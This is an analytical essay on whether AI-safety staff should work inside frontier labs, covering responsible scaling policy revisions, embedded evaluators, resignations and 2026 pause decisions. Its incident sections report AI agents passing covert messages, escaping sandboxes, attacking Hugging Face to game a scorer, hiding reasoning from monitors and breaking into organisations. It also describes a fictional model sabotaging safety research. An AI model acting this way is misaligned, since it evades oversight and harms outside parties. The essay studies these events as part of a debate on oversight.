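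Anthropic had already made smaller changes. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It also replaced a threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently with a "checkpoint", which triggers more testing but does not automatically require stricter safeguards. The revision did not only loosen the policy, since it also added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research.

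Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is much more demanding for the most capable models, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that list alone. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that it grades itself against but can change. It promises to delay while it has a clear lead. It also promises that if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

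Karnofsky explained the change publicly on the day it took effect. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 mainly to work on its policy, and pushed for the revision for about a year. He takes "significant responsibility" for it. He says the old policy worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable. The next level of safeguards would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by governments. The company's leaders thought they might well need that protection within about two years, and he saw no plausible way to provide it by then without slowing development so much that it would amount to a pause.

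Karnofsky also thought the promise was putting pressure on the people who assessed risk. If they concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have to stop or slow down, possibly at great cost and with little benefit to the public. He does not think they made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure to find that models were safe enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also lists this incentive among Anthropic's justifications, alongside the fear of falling behind less careful rivals. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use influence to set thresholds, because a strict rule gives people a reason to misjudge whether it applies.

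Karnofsky adds that thresholds did not give the clear warning their designers hoped for. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped in those circumstances would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

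Many readers were unconvinced. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told them on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. The commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and that a pause would really depend on whether its leaders thought it was a good idea. Another said that people had made career decisions because they believed the promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specific examples. He added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that METR's original proposal had included an exception for companies whose rivals rushed ahead.

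The critics seem right that the promise was worth little. Anthropic dropped it after about two years and five months, when the company expected that it might soon have to act on it. Karnofsky himself does not believe that a policy like this will make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. Anthropic did put off training its next model in November 2026, but it had dropped the promise nine months earlier.

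The less burdensome rules lasted better. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channel for reporting breaches and the safeguards it had already built against biological and chemical weapons. Karnofsky also describes staff hesitating to weaken those safeguards because they would have to explain the change in the next public report. But the policy's wording keeps changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. One change in this period strengthened the policy by letting the Trust ask for an outside review. Staff who want a rule to last should probably choose one that the company can carry out soon and that creates tools and habits it would find awkward to abandon.

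### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to interpret its rules too loosely. In September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its models and staff. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for independent auditors or evaluators.

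Evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, partly because Apollo shares Cotra's worry about internal use. Tests of the final model also reveal little about whether the company monitors all its systems or how it responds to a warning. Apollo's example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test held much earlier in development than a final test would be. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the idea, but its example is a good one.

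Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not seem to meet.

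Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks much stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

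This goes further than Anthropic's written policy required in February, when version 3.0 made outside review compulsory only if a Risk Report covered a highly capable model and its public version left out important information. But the new access is voluntary. Anthropic compares it to the way bank regulators station inspectors in large banks, though METR lacks a regulator's legal powers and is there because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law that would require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. Such a law would protect the access better than another company promise.

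OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge, though he hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of three employees OpenAI had recently dismissed believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, so their access is much less useful if staff are afraid to talk to them.

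### Why rules still depend on insiders

People who make the waiting argument can accept most of this and still reply that the people still working at the company will interpret the rules and rewrite them. At Anthropic, interpretation is the Responsible Scaling Officer's job. One of the policy's most important definitions, that of a highly capable model, depends on whether the company thinks the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to be sure whether its promises to delay apply. A researcher who gets a good rule adopted and then resigns leaves these judgements to other people.

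The same applies to revisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Karnofsky led the work of replacing the company's original commitments, but as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he was not there when it made them. He arrived more than a year later. He did not have to wait long for influence, since the policy was his main job from the start, and he spent a year on the revision rather than stepping in at one decisive moment. But anyone at Anthropic who wanted to keep the promise to pause had to be there during that year, because the policy was already finished when critics responded to his post.

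## The case against waiting inside

Some critics think that people who fear an AI catastrophe should not work inside these companies, whether to write rules or to wait for a decisive moment. They object that staff speed up the danger while they wait, that most will never have the power they imagine, and that those who keep quiet to protect their influence give outsiders a false picture of what people at the companies believe. Someone could accept any one of these objections and reject the others.

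### What the work does in the meantime

Joe Rogero always says no when software engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier company. He thinks the companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none of them is on track to make such AI safe. He thinks joining only to do safety research doesn't avoid the problem, because the companies use that research to improve their products. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It helps models do what people want, but it was also a breakthrough in making chatbots that people would pay for. Engineers can also treat tests for dangerous capabilities as targets and try to raise their models' scores.

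Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, adds that a safety team can help a company even if its research fails, because looking serious about safety makes it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Ellen also criticises 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs at these companies, and he asked it to put a warning next to each one. The organisation replied that working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. Its later career review is warier of the non-safety jobs.

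The usual defence is that someone else would take the job. A commenter told Ellen that the replacement would be less skilled and less worried, and that the company would still use safety as publicity. Rogero answers that this defence works only if the same person's work adds almost nothing to the company's capabilities and something substantial to safety, and he would not want humanity's future to depend on his being mediocre at his job.

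This objection is strong against anyone who takes a job building more capable models and hopes to be useful later. It is weaker against someone who monitors how a company uses its models internally, since that work is harder to turn into a better product. But the waiting argument gives people a reason to be careless about which job they take, because someone who joins to be present for a late decision may accept any role that keeps them close to it.

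Rogero would rather people worked on policy, or at organisations such as METR, Apollo and Redwood. His advice looks better now than when he gave it, because METR's researchers at Anthropic can see much of what employees see without building the product.

### Whether the influence ever arrives

Rogero has some sympathy for the idea of having people inside AI companies who could sound the alarm, but he doubts a newcomer could do it. Companies are afraid of leaks, so he expects them to keep the most important information among senior researchers and to tighten access as the stakes rise. Some people who already work there say privately that they would blow the whistle on an imminent danger, and a new employee is unlikely to know more than they do.

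Employees who wait inside may also speak up too late. Even if the law stops a company from firing a whistleblower, managers can move that person away from sensitive work, so each employee probably gets one chance to blow the whistle. They will want to save it for clear evidence, but Rogero doubts that a single clear tipping point will come. Evidence that alarms a researcher may mean little to a politician, so the researcher may keep waiting for something more convincing.

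Ellen worries more about employees losing control of their own work. Managers can order staff to do research they never signed up for and fire those who refuse. He notes that competition has changed all three leading companies. DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do more commercial research, OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, and Anthropic pitched investors a model ten times more capable.

One commenter under Ellen's post defended waiting. The commenter argued that nobody had blown the whistle because existing models could not yet threaten humanity and everyone already knew the companies were pursuing AGI. Accelerating while the danger was distant was different from accelerating when it was close, the commenter said, and people would give up their jobs when it was close. Ellen replied that by then the companies would have entrenched their market and political power, and almost no margin for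 safety would be left. Ellen wants staff to disclose present harms, such as copyrighted or illegal material in training data, so that courts and regulators can act early.

Both have a point. Jacob Coxon and David Robinson did wait for visible danger, leaving their companies in 2026 after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But like Ellen, they thought the companies' general direction was reason enough to resign, and neither left because of one secret discovery.

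### Silence that misleads outsiders

The most serious accusation is dishonesty. Connor Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, wrote *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* in 2023, after talking to many people about a pause in AI development. They complain that too many of these people thought stopping progress towards AGI would be great but infeasible, so they argued for something more modest and kept quiet about what they really wanted, in case it made them look extreme. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, whatever the motive, because it predictably leads others to believe something false.

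Leahy and Gabe's main example is the first safety frameworks. They say that many people privately thought a saner world would stop, but were much louder in praising the frameworks. Others then told Leahy and Gabe that they were in a minority, and that the AI safety community thought there was an acceptable way to carry on. On this account, anyone who stays quiet to protect their own influence reduces the influence of those who speak. Silence can also become permanent, which James Thomson called the effectiveness trap in 1968.

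Several readers objected. One said that most people would not call this lying, and that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15. Another doubted that most safety staff held the hidden belief, and worried that critics would treat real disagreement as dishonesty.

These objections weaken the use of the word "lying" more than they weaken the argument. A politician who hears ten safety researchers praise a framework, and none call for a stop, will conclude that none of them wants one. If most of them do, the politician has been badly misled, even though every statement was true. It is hard to know how often this happens. Coxon gave some evidence for it in his resignation thread, which Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces in part. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose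 their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". But he also thought that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the stakes, so some of the silence there may be sincere.

### Kokotajlo's bet

Daniel Kokotajlo made a bet much like the one the waiting argument recommends when he joined OpenAI with "substantial hope" that it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. He said it slowly became clear to him and many of his colleagues that this would not happen. He left in April 2024, having lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. Fortune (2024) reported that many other safety researchers left in the following months.

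Kokotajlo decided that his bet had failed before any decisive moment came. Working inside the company had taught him how its leaders would probably behave at such a moment, and someone who expects to be ignored has little reason to wait for it. Shlegeris might reply that such a company is where his ten worried employees are most needed, though more to build safeguards than to persuade the leadership.

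When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked losing equity he had already earned by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. After journalists published the terms, OpenAI said it would no longer take equity from people who refused to sign. That made it easier for later employees to leave and speak out, although it did not directly make any model safer.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026, believing it was more transparent about safety. After the Hugging Face attack, he told his bosses about his concerns and considered moving to a safety role, but decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Before leaving, he met Kokotajlo,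 who told him he was making the right decision.

He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, a date that PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) confirms. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would vest, so he could reasonably say he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

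Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which carries Coxon's thread in Turkish, shows that he was hopeful about agreements between American companies to limit their pace. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made them more feasible, but that preventing a global race might need a more drastic measure, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also argued that staff at a private company should not decide on everyone's behalf that the race is unavoidable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his appeal to other researchers to "take this moment to call for different conditions".

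Within roughly 48 hours of the post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million.

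It is much harder to say what else Coxon changed. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately" pacing AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a law against superintelligent models (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, endorsed voluntary steps to slow down. Later that week, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, but Coxon's part in this is uncertain because these other efforts were already under way.

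Lichtenberg attributes the attention mostly to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres earlier in 2026, so people were more receptive to bad news about AI than when Leike resigned. He also suggests there may have been an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence of whether he was right.

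The attention did get him a hearing before the New York City Council, where he testified on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. Kokotajlo and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner appeared remotely. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that he asked for a slowdown in frontier development. He thought one proposal, a "kill switch" for rogue AI systems, would help only in the short term. The council was also considering bills that would give whistleblowers a share of any fines and require outside checks on some systems before deployment in the city. Coxon strengthened a campaign that Menin was already running.

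People who favour staying can reply that a person can resign only once. Coxon acknowledged that his resignation would not slow the race on its own, and he can no longer see what Anthropic is doing. Those who favour staying can add that the same thread from an outsider would have gone largely unnoticed. That is surely true, but it doesn't justify waiting long to resign. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had neither seniority nor formal authority, yet he reached far more people than Leike, who had jointly led a team. Being a pretraining researcher may even have helped, because safety staff are easy to dismiss as people whose job is to worry.

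The comparison with Leike gives some support to waiting. If much the same message reached nearly 20 times as many people two years later, a resignation may be more valuable when delayed until the public is ready. But few people could have predicted when that would be.

### Robinson's resignation

Robinson had far more standing to lose. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led work on transparency and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He turned his influence into rules, as advocates of using influence early recommend.

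He published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems in use and then improving the safeguards. According to Globes, he argued that trial and error guarantees some errors, and that these become more serious as models become more capable. If one of them could mean losing control of AI for good, there may be no chance to fix it afterwards. He pointed out that OpenAI had tightened its security after the Hugging Face attack and then had another failure, in which a model in training got round limits on its internet access. The monitoring system should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff.

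Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, reports his view that AI companies don't know how to work like this "but other people do". However, according to C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*, he admitted that he was still working out how to put the idea into practice.

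OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It is hard to credit Robinson with any of this. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* notes that OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced models and cancelled its latest one in the weeks before.

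Robinson's departure raises problems for both sides. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety framework and does not think new rules will be enough, which is bad news for anyone hoping to secure their influence through such a framework. But he left when OpenAI was preparing to replace his framework, and in November the company weakened its wording on when the Safety Advisory Group reviews a decision. He might not have prevented that change by staying, but he was no longer there to argue against it.

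### Speaking out and staying

Coxon's post also drew public support from people who kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct about what staff believe, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

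This largely answers the charge of misleading silence, and Anthropic lost none of its safety staff as a result. Hubinger confirmed what his colleagues believe, but that doesn't mean he agreed that nobody should work there. Much of his audience, though, probably came to him because of Coxon. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing for a halt to the development of superintelligence, had cited Hubinger in 2025 as someone who could say such things and stay at Anthropic, but few people outside the field seem to have noticed until somebody resigned.

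Soares was arguing with Neel Nanda at the time. Critics had urged safety staff who would prefer a ban on AGI to say so publicly, and Nanda declined. He thought a ban was not remotely feasible politically, and that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy people at his company. He also thought senior leaders might start to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers, which would make it harder to improve those leaders' decisions. He preferred frank memos and open argument in internal channels.

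Soares replied that governments look to the companies for signs of danger, and that researchers who sound cheerful on podcasts suggest that scientists have things under control. He thought even 12 respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Nanda conceded that someone who watched his own long interview with 80,000 Hours might get false impressions of his views. He considered this a real drawback, but one worth accepting.

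Nanda also said he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees publicly asked for everyone, including their own employer, to be shut down. The July 2026 letter had more than 1,000 signatures, but it asked only for help with pacing AI development, so his prediction may still be right. The letter suggests that a moderate request can get many people to speak publicly at once, which protects each of them.

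The evidence on penalties for speaking out is mixed. In the same discussion, Leo Gao of OpenAI repeated his view that racing to build superintelligence is very bad, and a colleague who opposed any pause publicly supported his right to say so. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote that people there could voice such opinions internally without much harm to themselves, but would not vouch for other companies. Someone who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, often with nothing specific to be afraid of. Nanda expected that a researcher who kept raising the subject in interviews would lose permission to give them, and would risk being fired only if they kept giving them anyway.

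Employees risk more by sharing information than by sharing opinions. Ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* reports that, days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of passing sensitive information to outsiders. They are probably the three employees in CNBC's account. Researchers can apparently say publicly that AI might kill everyone and keep their jobs. At a decisive moment, though, the most useful warning would probably be a fact about a particular model, and an employee who disclosed that would risk much more than Hubinger did.

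## Whether the decisive moments are few and late

Anyone who saves their influence, or their one resignation, for a decisive moment assumes that such moments are rare and come late. The most detailed description of such a moment is fictional, so it is worth comparing with the decisions AI companies faced in 2026.

### A vote at a fictional company

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined company, OpenBrain, that hands most of its research over to its own AI systems during 2027. By September its newest model, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Then an older model finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its internal workings, which suggests that Agent-4 has been putting effort into sabotaging that research. Probes, which detect particular topics in a model's internal activity,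 also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to.

The safety staff circulate a memo and ask the company to stop using Agent-4 until they have tested it further. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Then someone leaks the memo to the New York Times. After a public backlash, the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, and the worried researchers ask it to end all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead. The chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and closer monitoring. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

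The scene is fiction, so the result is not evidence of how a real committee would vote. The scenario has two endings. The one in which OpenBrain races on was written first, because it seemed most plausible. The other starts from the same point and follows the course that seemed most likely to leave people in control. But the scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, so the scene is a fair guide to how informed people picture a decisive moment. It is also the kind of moment that the argument for waiting depends on, since one committee member changing sides would have tied the vote.

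Even so, the vote in *AI 2027* does not decide the outcome alone. The committee does not shut Agent-4 down. The company first locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share and brings in several dozen outside experts, who catch separate copies telling contradictory lies. It then shuts the model down. The safety staff had built the probes months before the vote. Some colleagues who sympathised with them were already gone, because in May the company had sidelined or fired people it thought might become whistleblowers.

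The scene also depends on one company being ahead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are each only a month behind, which it describes as closer to how things looked at the start of 2026. In that scenario, a 6–4 vote at one company would achieve much less unless the other two also slowed down.

### The Hugging Face incident

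The closest real parallel took place at OpenAI in 2026. In May and June the company trained several research models that it did not plan to release. The models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, copies of a model working on separate tasks, began leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. The first message dates from 12 May, and two weeks later an agent used Artifactory to reach the internet.

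In July OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that were stuck pooled their work, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they found about 1,200 agents on the message board, some 700 of which joined the attack. The agents already knew how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers as honestly found. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack did not raise their scores.

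People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of unauthorised internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, security staff began removing exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack, that its own agents were responsible.

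OpenAI refers only to "an internal team" and on-call staff, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them were safety staff. The independent investigation does not help much, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers what the agents did in the attack but leaves out most of what employees decided beforehand.

### Pausing and starting again

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it quickly stopped frontier models from running on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for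 two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August.

OpenAI did not say who made these decisions. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause, which suggests that nobody had to do much persuading. The evidence about safety staff is second-hand. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, chief executive of Every, who said researchers were worried because the problem was older and more widespread than they first thought.

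During the same weeks, OpenAI made another decision, about Astra, a model that had nothing to do with the attack. After a few days of testing, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. For this decision, the company already had a threshold, in a framework it had first published in December 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

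Part of its evidence came from a new test, in which OpenAI added traps to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the Hugging Face attack, went for the traps in 56% of tests run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. This was useful evidence, but the test was modelled on the last incident, and the next one may look different.

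The next one came less than three weeks later. A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and on 20 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which let them "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet", according to a statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it.

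On 22 October METR and Redwood described further weaknesses, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the fixes. There is no public account of what OpenAI's safety staff thought about restarting training.

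Anthropic had similar problems. Its staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, which the company disclosed on 30 July. In August it said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Safety work, or at least a thorough review, helped uncover the break-ins, but Anthropic has not made clear who proposed the pause.

### Withholding a model

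Not every decision followed an accident. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It restricted access to the preview version. Company policy assigns such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic has not disclosed how long they had to decide or what its safety staff advised.

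The clearest sign of staff influence came on 28 September, when OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and the company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. This is the closest real equivalent to the researchers' briefing in *AI 2027*. But OpenAI was already eight days into a training pause, so its executives may have needed little persuading. The researchers' influence would be easier to judge if we knew when they first objected and whether executives wanted to release the model at that point.

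Staff were still arguing about such questions two months later. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to unwire.hk's Chinese summary of that report, *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), some of the models left out parts of their reasoning or gave explanations that would satisfy a monitor but did not match their reasoning. Employees were discussing whether to keep the strongest models for internal use or release them only for particular purposes, such as scientific research. Some wanted to stop training new models, while others thought they could solve the safety problems. Neither company had made a formal decision by 24 November.

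Six days later, Anthropic paused general releases of its most advanced new models and delayed its next training run. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that, under another new rule, the company will wait 14 days after training a model before using it to research future models. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the pause, so it had reason to worry about how investors would react. Amodei presented the changes as his own attempt to hold Anthropic to a higher standard, and there is no public evidence that pressure from staff, including the employees in Mills's report, caused them.

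### How often the moments came

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Time to decide | Known part of safety staff | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April | The model's hacking ability | Not public | Not public | Anthropic later updated its Mythos models |
| OpenAI pauses after the Hugging Face attack, July | The attack | Very short after 20 July, but eight weeks after the first signs | Not public | Work resumed in stages, with the largest run restarting on 28 August |
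| OpenAI limits work on Astra, 7 August | Test results | A few days | Experts assessed the model; their roles are not public | OpenAI judged it fit for release on 1 September |
| Anthropic pauses some training environments, summer | Apparently its own models' break-ins | Not public | Staff reviewed past evaluations | The pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training, 20 September | A model reaching the internet | Apparently under a day | Not public | Training resumed on 1 October |
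| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour | Not public | Researchers raised concerns | No reported release |
| Anthropic pauses releases and delays training, 30 November | No incident, according to Amodei | Anthropic chose the timing | Not public | Training due to begin in January |

That is seven decisions in eight months, so the moments were not few. OpenAI also reversed most of its decisions within weeks, as it had intended from the start. An employee who misjudged the July pause had another chance to argue in August and two more in September. This weakens the case for keeping quiet until one decisive moment, because people who speak up early can learn which arguments work and try again.

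Some of the moments were also much smaller than a committee vote. The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June had a better chance of preventing the attack than anyone who met on 20 July. OpenAI has since changed the rules for people in their position. When its monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This gives some safety staff limited formal authority, which they mostly lack on larger questions. It may not last, since OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

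Anthropic's 14-day wait also turns a rare decision into a regular one, because people can now object each time before the company uses a new model to build the next. The wait slows progress little while AI only assists with research. If a model as fast as Agent-4 ever existed, a company would lose about two years of algorithmic progress by waiting 14 days, and its leaders would be under great pressure to shorten the wait.

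But a decisive moment is hard to undo, and the 2026 decisions mostly weren't. OpenAI could restart a training run or change its mind about a release. These decisions may have been practice for one later choice that nobody can reverse, such as whether to let a model that might be deceptive design its successor. The events of 2026 don't rule this out, but they suggest that employees will face many smaller decisions first, and that leaders will judge employees partly by how they behaved in those.

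### Choices that come earlier

A rival view is that leaders have little left to decide by the time they meet, because earlier and smaller choices have already fixed most of the outcome. These include which tests to build, what to record and which thresholds to write down. If this is right, safety staff should care less about attending the final meetings and more about the test results, records and thresholds that leaders will have when they decide.

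The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for this. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flagged suspicious behaviour. It used them on many of its frontier training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this behaviour. Still, whoever decided where the monitors would run probably had more effect on July's events than any executive did that month.

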